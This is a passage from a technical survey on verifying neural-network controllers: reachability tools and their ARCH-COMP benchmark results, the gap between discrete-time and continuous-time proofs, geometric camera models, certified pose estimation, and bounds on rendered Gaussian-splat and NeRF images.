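Some methods therefore combine the two approaches. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) unrolls a few steps, returns to boxes, and repeats. Unrolling m steps at a time also requires separate bounds for steps 1 to m − 1, because a violation could occur at any of them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) works one step at a time but passes on linear expressions in the starting state instead of boxes. The paper compares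 its tool, DiffReach, with CROWN applied to all steps jointly, using an untrained network as the model of the motion. Over ten steps, the joint bounds were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. The difference in tightness may be larger over longer horizons, where errors have more time to build up.

### Three families of tools

Tools for closed loops differ mainly in how they represent sets and whether they use the same representation for the plant and the network. Some apply control theory's set representations to both. CORA, developed at the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. The coordinates of each point in such a set are polynomials in a few variables that each range from −1 to 1. The parabola that needed thousands of boxes is a single polynomial zonotope, the set of points (α, α²). Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial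 zonotopes, so plants with polynomial equations need no relaxation. In practice, though, a tool has to drop some terms to keep the polynomials short. POLAR uses Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that contains the remaining error.

For sines and sigmoids, such tools substitute a polynomial and add an error bound. The polynomial usually comes from a Taylor series, which is most accurate near the centre of the set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that this can fail badly on wide sets. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, Taylor bounds of degree 10 were 30 million times too wide, and raising the degree made them worse. Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function evenly over the whole range, gave bounds 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Steep sigmoids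 cause the same problem, as in controllers that blend quickly from one behaviour to another.

CROWN-Reach and immrax analyse the network and the plant separately. Both bound the network with CROWN; CROWN-Reach follows the plant with Taylor models, while immrax originally used intervals. Separating the analyses makes larger networks practical, but passing results between them can lose information. According to Shen and Chou, CROWN-Reach converts the plant's Taylor model to a box before bounding the network. Its developers describe the step from the network back to the plant as more precise, because it inserts the network's linear bounds into the Taylor model symbolically.

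OVERTVerify and OvertPoly encode the plant and the network together as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, a 0-or-1 variable records whether it is off or on. Other 0-or-1 variables select a piece of a piecewise-linear enclosure of the plant. A general-purpose solver then finds the largest and smallest possible value of each state variable. This encoding keeps all the relationships between variables, but the number of combinations of 0-or-1 values grows quickly, and sigmoid and tanh controllers are not supported.

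### How CLIPPER works

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant but replaces the mixed-integer solver with linear bound propagation and branch-and-bound.

It begins by enclosing each nonlinear function in F. It lays a grid over the current range of the state variables and gives each grid point a lower and an upper value. It then divides the grid cells into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and joins the values with flat pieces. The result is a polyhedral enclosure, which consists of two faceted surfaces with the function between them.

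Linear bound propagation needs one plane per side, so CLIPPER next relaxes the enclosure to a single lower plane and a single upper plane. For the lower bound, it picks a slope and shifts the plane until it lies on or below the lower value at every grid point. The plane then lies on or below the flat pieces between those points, and therefore on or below the function. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes by gradient steps, as α,β-CROWN does for ReLUs.

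For x² on the interval from 0 to 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the upper values can be 0, 1 and 4, because a straight line between two points on the curve lies above the curve between them. Lowering each value by 1/4 gives valid lower values of −0.25, 0.75 and 3.75. With slope 2, the highest permitted lower line is 2x − 1.25 and the lowest permitted upper line is 2x, so the bounds are 1.25 apart. CLIPPER can tighten the bounds by refinement, dividing the grid at one of its points and relaxing each part separately. After a split at 1, slope 1 on the left gives x − 0.25 and x, and slope 3 on the right gives 3x − 2.25 and 3x − 2, so the bounds are 0.25 apart on both parts.

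CLIPPER inserts these planes into the graph of the unrolled loop, where they serve as the relaxation of the plant. If the resulting bounds do not prove the property, CLIPPER can split either the range of an input to one of the controller's neurons, as in ordinary network verification, or the range of a state variable at any time step. For instance, splitting the range of the speed at step 15 refines every enclosure at that step that depends on speed. The planes for later steps then hold only for runs that pass through the chosen part, so CLIPPER has to recompute the later boxes for each part.

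CLIPPER computes how strongly the final bound depends on each neuron and state variable, and splits the one it depends on most. It splits a neuron's range at the midpoint and a state variable's range at the grid point nearest the midpoint, whereas GenBaB looks up an optimised split point. Because unrolling takes longer, CLIPPER first tries the stepwise method and uses the unrolled graph only for the time steps where the check fails.

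### Results on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural-network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine of the systems in the 2025 competition. They left out three other systems, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system that switches between nine networks. The table gives times in seconds. A dash means the tool failed or its bounds were too loose, and "n/s" means the tool does not support the instance. An asterisk marks a specification that does not hold.

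| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 | 111.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562.0 | 984.0 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | n/s | n/s |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | n/s | n/s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 |
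| Single pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | n/s | n/s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | n/s | n/s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | n/s | n/s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | n/s | n/s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | n/s | n/s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | n/s | n/s |

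CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, CORA 8, immrax 7, and the other three tools 4 each. For the four specifications that do not hold, "solved" means that the tool computed the reachable sets up to the time limit. Akinwande and colleagues kept these instances to compare speed and tightness. Of the other eight specifications, which could be proved, CLIPPER proved six, CORA five and immrax three. CLIPPER's one additional proof over CORA was for attitude control.

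CLIPPER was much faster than the two tools based on mixed-integer programs. On the unicycle it took 79 seconds, compared with more than an hour for OvertPoly and four and a half hours for OVERTVerify. CORA had the smallest final set on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER, and was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation instances. The vehicle turns in all three, which rotates the set of possible positions. CORA's sets can rotate too, but CLIPPER reports axis-aligned boxes and has to split more often to counter the wrapping effect. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA was faster.

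Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control benchmarks to computation that grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network. This explanation is doubtful. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the original continuous-time benchmarks, CORA verified attitude control in 5 seconds and the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, in 33 seconds. The comparison with CLIPPER used simplified versions that advance in fixed steps, for which CORA has a separate mode. CROWN-Reach had no such mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code.

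They also tested two of CLIPPER's design choices. Enclosing the unicycle's speed × cosine terms as a whole was faster but looser than bounding the cosine and the product separately. With 96 parts in each case, splitting states at any time step instead of only at the start made the final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle but took 25% longer. On attitude control, it made the set 1.7 times smaller and took 15% longer.

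The benchmarks do not test whether splitting neurons and states together helps, because CLIPPER never chose to split a neuron. The controllers are small, and most of the error came from the plant. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first stepwise pass.

### What a proof in discrete time leaves out

The formula for "next" is the forward Euler method, which assumes that all rates of change stay constant during a step. A proof about this formula guarantees nothing about a plant that moves continuously, because the formula's result differs from the plant's true state at the end of each step. The plant might also enter an unsafe region and leave it between two steps.

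The choice of model can change the answer. ARCH-COMP's original benchmarks use a continuous plant and a controller that updates at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. The tool immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so its developers analyse that version instead. Together with the results of Akinwande and colleagues, this gives three answers for some benchmarks:

| Specification | Euler steps | Continuous plant, control held between updates | Continuous plant and control |
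|---|---|---|---|
| TORA 2 and 3 | fails | holds | holds |
| Single pendulum | fails | holds | fails |
| Airplane | fails | fails | not reported |

TORA is an example of how the Euler method can cause such a difference. In this system, a rotating weight is supposed to steady a cart on a spring. Without control, the cart swings back and forth with constant amplitude, but the Euler formula multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²) in every step of length δ. Over the ten half-second steps of TORA 2 and 3, the amplitude triples. The weight is too weak to compensate, so the simulated cart misses a goal region that the cart reaches in continuous time.

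The published definition of TORA 1 seems to contain an error for the same reason. It gives a step length of one second and requires the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2. With steps that long, the Euler formula puts the position below −2.3 at the third step from every permitted starting state, whatever the controller does. Five tools still proved the property, so they presumably used shorter steps.

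Xie and Alanwar's proofs are also about discrete steps, but they list what else a proof about the continuous plant needs. For each step, the verifier has to bound the difference between the formula and the true motion and add this bound to the computed set, so that the set is valid at the end of the step. It also needs a second set that contains all states during the step. Programs called validated integrators can supply both.

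### Proofs in continuous time

A validated integrator can bound the motion during a step by guessing a range and checking that the plant cannot leave it. Suppose x starts at 1 and changes at the rate −x, and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. The integrator guesses that x stays between 0.8 and 1.1. The decrease up to any moment in the step is then between 0 and 0.11, so x is between 0.89 and 1. This range lies inside the guess, which proves that the guess holds at every moment of the step. If the new range were not inside the guess, the integrator would try a wider guess or a shorter step.

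DiffReach applies this check to Taylor models. At each control update, it bounds the network's output with CROWN. It then treats the output as an extra, constant state variable and computes the plant's motion in several shorter steps until the next update. In a test on a quadrotor, DiffReach produced much tighter sets than immrax, whose sets became infinitely large in up to 95% of cases. When Shen and Chou made the time horizon five times longer, 42% of DiffReach's sets also became infinitely large. Splitting the starting states reduced this to 24%.

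At ARCH-COMP 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach each solved 11 of the 12 instances in the table above in their original continuous-time form, proving ten and finding a counterexample for the airplane. That is one more than CLIPPER solved in discrete time, and the 11 include the quadrotor, which no tool solved in the discrete version. CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach, which also uses Taylor models for the plant, could prove the property only for a set of starting states 100 times narrower in each variable.

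No tool solved the docking benchmark, although the spacecraft's equations of motion are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. Training can also affect verification time. On the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2 seconds to verify one trained to be robust to uncertainty about its state. All the controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The benchmarks and the set of solved instances were almost unchanged from 2025, and the main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster.

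Engineers usually prefer frequent control updates because the controller can respond sooner, but they also make verification harder because the verifier can lose precision at each update. In the competition's cart-pole benchmark, the controller has to balance a pole for ten seconds and updates every 0.02 seconds, so the verifier has to bound the network and the plant 500 times. Only CORA succeeded, after its developers had shrunk the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original size.

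ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, avoid counting updates by assuming that the controller reacts continuously. They divide the state space into cells and fit a linear function to the controller's output around each cell. A neural-network verifier can then bound the largest difference between the network and the linear function. They replace the controller with the linear function plus a disturbance of that size, which CORA can analyse together with the plant. The linear function has to be valid wherever the state might go during the time examined, which is not known in advance. They therefore estimate this region by simulation, enlarge it, and check afterwards that CORA's sets stayed inside. If the sets did not, they start again with a larger region. They applied the method to a taxiing aircraft and found that existing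 verifiers had difficulty bounding the difference between the network and the linear function.

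## Cameras described by geometry

In the closed loops of the previous section, the controller receives the plant's state directly. A vision controller receives an image instead, which adds a third function to the loop:

next(x) = P(x, u(o(x))).

Here o maps the state x to a camera image, the controller u maps the image to an action, and P is the plant's motion over one step. A verifier has to bound all three. The controller's weights and the plant's equations of motion are known, but o rarely has a formula because an image depends on everything in front of the lens. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes the lack of a formula as a fundamental obstacle for complex scenes. For these scenes, some researchers train a network to replace the camera. For a scene made of a few objects with known shapes, geometry can provide the formula.

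### Why separate limits on each pixel are not enough

A standard robustness proof lets every pixel vary a little on its own. Suppose a camera looks at a bright line, one pixel wide, on a dark background. The camera's position is slightly uncertain, so in a given row the line may fall on pixel 40, 41 or 42, and only three images of that row are possible. A box that contains all three has to let each of these pixels range from dark to bright independently, so it also contains an image with no line and one with a line three pixels wide. If the line could fall on any of 20 pixels, the box would contain about a million on-off patterns, of which only 20 are possible.

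A controller that steers by the line may do anything when the line is missing, and the verifier would then fail to prove a property that holds for every real view. The cause is the same as in the two-neuron network, where interval arithmetic ignored that both neurons depended on x₂. Here, all the pixels depend on the camera's position, and useful bounds have to preserve that dependence. The problem is worse when the camera turns, because a slight change of angle can alter every pixel.

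### From a point in space to a pixel

The pinhole model describes a camera as a single point through which all light passes on its way to a flat sensor. It first expresses each point of the scene relative to the camera. If p is the point's position on an object, R is a rotation matrix and t a shift, then

(X, Y, Z) = R·p + t,

where X is the distance to the side, Y the vertical distance and Z the distance ahead. For an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, the point appears at column and row

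w/2 + f·X/Z and h/2 + f·Y/Z.

The focal length f, measured here in pixels, determines how strongly the lens magnifies.

If a camera has f = 250 and an image 200 pixels wide, a runway edge 20 metres to the right and 200 metres ahead appears at column 100 + 250 × 20/200 = 125. At 400 metres ahead, it appears at column 112.5, closer to the centre because of perspective.

If the distance is only known to lie between 190 and 210 metres, the edge falls between columns 123.8 and 126.3. The only nonlinear operation is 1/Z, and its chord and midpoint tangent give linear bounds on the column that are never more than 0.07 pixels apart. Turning the camera adds sines, cosines and products, for which verifiers also have linear bounds. The division can be bounded as long as every point stays in front of the camera, so that Z cannot reach zero.

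Projecting points is therefore fairly easy to verify. The next step, turning these positions into pixel values, is harder. In a black-and-white image, a pixel flips from 0 to 1 as soon as an edge crosses it.

### A runway camera built from ReLUs

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, expressed a pinhole camera as a ReLU network so that existing network verifiers could handle it. During landing, the camera faces a runway made up of two lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. Its image has 16 × 16 pixels, each either on or off.

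A ReLU network cannot divide by a distance exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoided the division by changing coordinates. They described the aircraft's state by where the two end points of a runway line appear in the image, instead of by altitude, distance and pitch. This gives four numbers, ζ₁ to ζ₄, and they added the combination ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃ as a fifth. The change moves the sines and divisions from the camera model into the equations of motion.

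In the new coordinates, drawing the line means finding the pixels it crosses. A line crosses a pixel if it intersects one of the pixel's four edges. Two segments intersect if the end points of each lie on opposite sides of the other, which takes four numbers to check. The sign of each number shows on which side an end point lies, and all four are weighted sums of the five coordinates. Two numbers a and b have the same sign if

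|a + b| = |a| + |b|.

For example, when a = 3 and b = −1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4, so the points lie on opposite sides. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The minimum that combines the results for the four edges can also be written with ReLUs. The weights follow from the pixel positions, so the network needs no training.

The complete test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 17,408 per line for a 16 × 16 image, while the controller has only 256. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that their network reproduces the pinhole camera's images exactly, but exact reproduction requires a final threshold, which ReLUs can only approximate with a steep ramp.

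Joining the camera model to the controller gives one network that maps the aircraft's state to its action. To verify a landing, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the space of new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and built a simplified model of the flight as a series of moves between cubes. They then determined how much the controller's action could vary within a cube before the model reached an unsafe state. For each cube, a verifier only had to prove that the action never differs from the action at the centre by more than this limit.

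The verifier took an average of 76 seconds per cube in the timed samples. At that rate, all the cubes would take three and a half days. The result is also weaker than a proof of a safe landing. The model covered 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the permitted variation in pitch was 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second, a very loose limit for an aircraft.

### Bounding a rotated picture

A camera model can also start with a picture of the object and move it, instead of drawing the object from its corners. Rotating the picture means finding, for each pixel of the new image, the matching point in the original and taking a weighted average of the pixels around it. The computation graph for this contains a sine, a cosine, absolute values, maxima and products that all depend on the same angle. Bounding them one at a time gives loose results because it ignores this shared dependence, as in the example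 x(1 − x).

DeepG, which Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, treats the whole path from the angle to one pixel's brightness as a single function. It samples this function at several angles and uses linear programming to fit a line as closely as possible below the samples. The function may still dip below the line between two samples. DeepG therefore computes a limit L on how fast the difference r between the function and the line can change. On a piece of width d with midpoint m, the difference is at least

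r(m) − L·d/2.

Suppose r(m) is 0.02 and L is 3 per degree. On a piece 0.04 degrees wide, the difference could fall to −0.04, so DeepG would have to lower the line by 0.04. On a piece 0.01 degrees wide, the difference cannot fall below 0.005, so the line can stay in place. DeepG keeps dividing the piece with the lowest bound until the remaining error is within a set tolerance. LinSyn works similarly but uses an SMT solver for the final check.

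The linear programs and repeated divisions make DeepG slow. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced both with fixed formulas that a GPU can evaluate for many pixels at once. Their version is up to 526 times faster with equivalent precision, and they built it into auto_LiRPA. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and aim to verify networks that detect runways.

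### Moving each object separately

DeepG applies one transformation to the whole image, but the parts of a real scene move differently. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore splits the scene into objects and gives each its own transformation. Its main example is Acrobot, a simulated pair of arms in which the first swings from a fixed pivot and the second hangs from the end of the first.

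Acrobot's state consists of two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, and two angular velocities, but the image depends only on the angles. In the image, the first arm rotates by θ₁, and the second rotates by θ₂ and then shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the first arm in pixels. Suppose the first arm is 30 pixels long, θ₁ lies between 45 and 50 degrees, and θ₂ lies between 10 and 13 degrees. The point where the second arm is attached can then move by about 2.6 pixels. The method has to bound every image that these two angle ranges can produce.

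Each arm has a mask α that is 1 where the arm covers a pixel, 0 where it does not, and in between at the arm's edges. DeepG computes linear bounds for both the colours and the masks. The method then puts the picture back together with a formula from computer graphics called alpha compositing. For a background Y₀ and arms with colours Y₁ and Y₂, each pixel is

Y = Y₀(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + α₁Y₁(1 − α₂) + α₂Y₂.

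Where the second arm covers the pixel completely, α₂ is 1 and the formula gives Y₂, so the second arm hides the first. For a pixel at the edge of the first arm and outside the second, the formula gives 1 − 0.8α₁ if the white background has brightness 1 and the first arm has brightness 0.2. If α₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the pixel's brightness lies between 0.52 and 0.68.

The formula contains only sums and products, so CROWN can bound each pixel by linear functions of the rotations and shifts instead of fixed numbers. When CROWN carries these bounds through the controller, terms from different pixels of the same arm can cancel, which a box of separate pixel limits would prevent. However, the method reduces the next states to a box at the end of each time step, which causes the wrapping effect. Estornell and colleagues expect that unrolling several steps or adding branch-and-bound would give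 tighter results.

The tests covered Acrobot, Pendulum and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The controllers were fully connected networks with six layers. The largest images had 100 × 100 pixels in three colour channels, or 30,000 inputs. The table shows the time in seconds needed to bound the images for one time step.

| Image size in pixels | Acrobot | CartPole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
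| 10 × 10 | 2.34 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 25 × 25 | 4.92 | 4.83 | 0.36 |
| 50 × 50 | 6.03 | 5.96 | 1.13 |
| 100 × 100 | 26.20 | 17.28 | 4.32 |

The time grows more slowly than the number of pixels. A 100 × 100 Acrobot image has 16 times as many pixels as a 25 × 25 one but took only about five times as long. The time also depends on how uncertain the state is, because DeepG needs more work for wider ranges of angles.

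Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets that they consider useful for several steps on all three systems. They say earlier methods could not produce such sets for CartPole or Acrobot even for a single step. The sets became looser over time, especially for Acrobot's second arm, and the loosest Acrobot bounds came from the largest images. Image size may not be the only cause, because each size had its own controller, and some controllers may behave less predictably than others. The experiments compare the sets with simulated states but include no proofs of a safety property, so they don't show how long a task the method could verify.

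### From an image to a set of poses

The methods above start from a set of states and compute which images are possible. Certified pose estimation instead starts from one image and computes a set guaranteed to contain the camera's pose (its position and orientation).

Suppose the runway edge from the earlier example is 20 metres to the right and appears within half a pixel of column 125. Then 5,000/Z lies between 24.5 and 25.5, so the distance lies between 196.1 and 204.1 metres. If the edge appears within half a pixel of column 112, the distance lies between 400 and 435 metres. The same half-pixel uncertainty gives a range of 8 metres in the first case and 35 in the second, so results are less precise for distant objects.

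In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) apply this idea to all six pose variables, three for position and three for angles. Before any flight or drive, they divide the possible poses into thousands of boxes. For each box, they use polynomial zonotopes to enclose everywhere each corner of a known object, such as a runway marking, could appear in the image. From these regions they compute all the pixels that the object could light up.

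When a camera image arrives, the method discards every box of poses that could not have produced the lit pixels. It then narrows the remaining boxes by requiring each corner of the object to lie in a lit pixel within that corner's computed region. Because the method tracks how the corner's position depends on the pose, this requirement becomes a set of linear constraints on the pose. It returns the union of the narrowed boxes.

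Ladner and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated images of a runway and 138 real images of a road sign for slow vehicles. The real images came from an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness, so it detects edges well. The table shows averages and gives the volume of the final set as a share of all poses considered.

| Object and images | Boxes at the start | Boxes after filtering | Seconds per image | Remaining volume |
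|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway digits "30", simulated | 5,979 | 42 | 2.8 | 0.16% |
| Runway letter "R", simulated | 3,966 | 29 | 2.1 | 0.30% |
| Runway stripes, simulated | 1,405 | 31 | 2.1 | 0.64% |
| Road sign, raw real images | 666 | 89 | 3.4 | 5.54% |
| Road sign, denoised real images | 666 | 49 | 2.1 | 1.17% |

The final set contained the true pose in every case. Because volume is the product of six ranges, a set with only 0.16% of the volume still covers about a third of each range if it shrinks equally in all six directions. The guarantee for the real images also depends on a noise limit of 1% of the pixels, which Ladner and colleagues chose by experiment.

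In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) instead train a network, the encoder, to estimate the pose and then bound its error. Their geometric generative model is a successor to the runway camera of NNLander-VeriF. It can draw any flat object made of polygons from any pose, and its weights again come from geometry instead of training. It supplies the encoder's training images and a grid of test poses that covers the whole permitted range.

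The error bound extends the test results to the poses between the grid points:

(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here η is the grid spacing, ε the largest error at any grid point, and δ the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ how fast the estimate changes with the image. For the road sign, Santa Cruz and colleagues use η = 50 mm, δ = 0, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.165 and ε = 375 mm, which gives a bound of 434 mm. The corresponding bound on the angles is 21.8 degrees. For a model of runway markings 30 centimetres long, the bounds are 2,033 mm and 31.5 degrees.

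These bounds are wide. The camera was between 1.2 and 4 metres from the runway model and up to 0.6 metres off centre in each direction. An estimator that always guessed the middle of this region would be off by at most 1.64 metres, which is less than the certified bound. The sign's bound is more informative, but it is still large for a camera at most 1.5 metres away. Typical errors were much smaller, with medians of 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the runway markings, so the worst poses determine the bounds.

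The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the image changes at most in proportion to the change in pose, but a pixel that is either on or off can flip after any movement, however small. The bound needs another term to account for these flips. This term might be small, because Santa Cruz and colleagues trained the encoder to react weakly to individual pixels. The method of Ladner and colleagues does not rely on the proportionality assumption.

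The encoder's main advantage is speed. On a GPU, it processed 27 filtered versions of an image in about 4 milliseconds, while Ladner and colleagues' method, written in MATLAB and run on a CPU, took two to three seconds per image.

### Using the pose set for control

A set of poses can serve as a measurement with a known maximum error. Both 2026 papers suggest passing it to an estimator that also uses the last known set and the equations of motion to predict where the vehicle could be now. The true pose must lie in both sets, so the estimator can keep only their overlap. For example, if the prediction puts the runway edge between 190 and 200 metres away and the image puts it between 196.1 and 204.1, the distance must be between 196.1 and 200 metres.

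A controller that takes a state as input can then use a point in this set, such as its centre. This removes the camera from the verifier's computation graph. The controller's input becomes the true state plus an error within certified limits, and the methods of the previous section can treat this error as another disturbance. The limits have to be tight, because the controller must be safe for every error they allow. Neither paper verifies a control loop built this way, and Santa Cruz and colleagues leave the analysis of uncertainty over many images to future work.

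### Known shapes, plain backgrounds and steady light

Geometry can replace the camera only if someone can describe in advance what the camera will record. Estornell and colleagues need a mask for every object and a formula that links the object's movement to the state. This is simple for a flat simulated drawing, but scenes with texture and depth need a full renderer. The pose estimators need a clearly visible object with known dimensions, and Santa Cruz and colleagues also require it to be flat. Symmetry is also a problem, because the sign for slow vehicles looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore exclude the ambiguous orientations from the permitted range.

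Background objects can resemble part of the target or change the encoder's estimate. To remove them, Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the possible poses into cells and compute, for each cell, every pixel that the target could cover. They delete everything outside this area before running the encoder. The guarantee holds only if the background left inside the area affects no more pixels than the noise limit allows. They tried this on 1,320 real frames of the runway model, but the distance varied by only 20 centimetres and the partition ignored sideways movement.

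The proofs account for lighting and occlusion only through such noise limits, if at all. NNLander-VeriF allows no image noise. Santa Cruz and colleagues limit the number of wrong pixels, which can form any pattern, but an object that hides much of the target or a change in lighting across the whole image would exceed that limit. Ladner and colleagues also assume that noise never switches off a pixel along the target's edge. DeepG's transformations can include changes in brightness and contrast, but Estornell and colleagues used only movements.

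## Bounds on photorealistic rendered images

When a scene is too complex to describe with handwritten formulas, software can reconstruct it from photographs and draw it from new viewpoints. Two common formats are Gaussian splats, which describe a scene as a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs, and neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store it in neural networks. In both, a fixed calculation turns the camera's pose into an image. A verifier that can bound every operation in this calculation can compute an abstract image, which gives lower and upper bounds on every pixel that hold for all poses in a given range.

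Li and colleagues call this abstract rendering and published it in two stages. Their March 2025 preprint covers only Gaussian splats, using a tool called AbstractSplat. The December 2025 NeurIPS paper, with Ji as first author, adds NeRFs, a third bounding technique and tests on image-recognition networks. Its tool is called AbstractRender.

### From scene to pixel

A splat scene may contain hundreds of thousands of Gaussians. Each has a centre, a colour c, an opacity o between 0 and 1, and a covariance matrix that sets its size, shape and orientation. To colour one pixel, the renderer first converts every Gaussian to camera coordinates. It then projects each one onto the image, using the pinhole model for the centre. The covariance becomes a 2 × 2 matrix S that describes an ellipse in the image.

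Next, the renderer computes how strongly each Gaussian covers the pixel. For a pixel at position u and a projected centre m, this effective opacity is

a = o · exp(−½ (u − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (u − m)).

For example, a round splat with opacity 0.9 and a standard deviation of 2 pixels has an effective opacity of 0.9 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.55 at a pixel 2 pixels from its centre. Finally, the renderer sorts the Gaussians by depth, nearest first, and blends their colours:

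colour = a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂c₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃c₃ + …

Each factor 1 − a is the share of light from behind a Gaussian that passes through it. If the nearest Gaussian has a = 0.5 and brightness 0.2, and the next has a = 0.8 and brightness 0.9, together they contribute 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.46.

For a NeRF, the renderer instead follows a ray from the camera through the pixel and picks N evenly spaced points up to a distance L. At each point, one network returns a density o and another returns a colour, which may depend on the viewing direction. The effective opacity of a point is 1 − exp(−oL/N). With points 10 cm apart and a density of 5 per metre, it is about 0.39. The renderer then blends the points with the same formula as for splats, but does not have to sort them because they already lie in order along the ray.

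Verifiers have good bounds for most of these operations, but not for the inverse S⁻¹, the sorting, or the blending sum with its growing products. Standard tools have no rule for sorting. They can write the inverse and the blending sum as products and divisions, but the resulting bounds are loose.

### Inverting a matrix

The usual formula for the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix divides each entry by the determinant, which depends on the same entries. Suppose a diagonal matrix has diagonal entries p, between 0.6 and 0.9, and q, between 0.9 and 1.3. The first entry of the inverse is q/(pq) = 1/p, so it lies between 1.11 and 1.67. Interval arithmetic that bounds q and pq separately gives a wider range, from 0.77 to 2.41, because it ignores that both depend on q. Linear bounds are also too wide for this reason, but by less.

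Li and colleagues use a Taylor series instead. They choose a reference matrix X₀ in the middle of the range, invert it once, and define Δ = (X₀ − X)X₀⁻¹. Then X = (I − Δ)X₀, where I is the identity matrix, and

X⁻¹ = X₀⁻¹(I + Δ + Δ² + Δ³ + …).

This is the matrix version of 1/(1 − r) = 1 + r + r² + …, and it converges if the norm ‖Δ‖ is below 1. If the tool stops after Δᵏ, the omitted terms add up to at most

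‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖Δ‖).

AbstractSplat subtracts this remainder from the finite sum to get a lower bound and adds it to get an upper bound, so the two bounds always enclose the inverse. They are tighter because the first two terms are linear in X, so linear bound propagation represents them exactly, and the later terms are small. If ‖Δ‖ is too large for the series to converge, AbstractSplat splits the input range until it does.

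In the papers' example, the top-left entry lies between 0.60 and 0.90, the bottom-right entry between 0.90 and 1.30, and the other two between −0.02 and 0.02. The width of the bounds is the square root of the sum of the squared widths of the inverse's four entries. The determinant formula gives a width of 1.22, the series 0.70 and sampling 0.66. ‖Δ‖ is at most about 0.27, so with k = 8, the preprint's default, the remainder is below 0.00002. Nearly all of the difference between the series and sampling widths therefore comes from relaxing the powers of Δ. Both papers print one of the limits as −0.2 instead of −0.02. This must be a misprint, because −0.2 would make the true width about 0.79, and valid bounds could not then have a width of 0.70.

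The series doesn't help much with long, thin Gaussians, whose matrices are nearly singular. In one case from the preprint, the entries of the covariance matrix varied by about 1% or less, but the bounds on one entry of the inverse ran from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians, which made the pixel bounds much tighter, but any proof then applies to the retrained scene rather than the original.

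### Comparing depths in pairs

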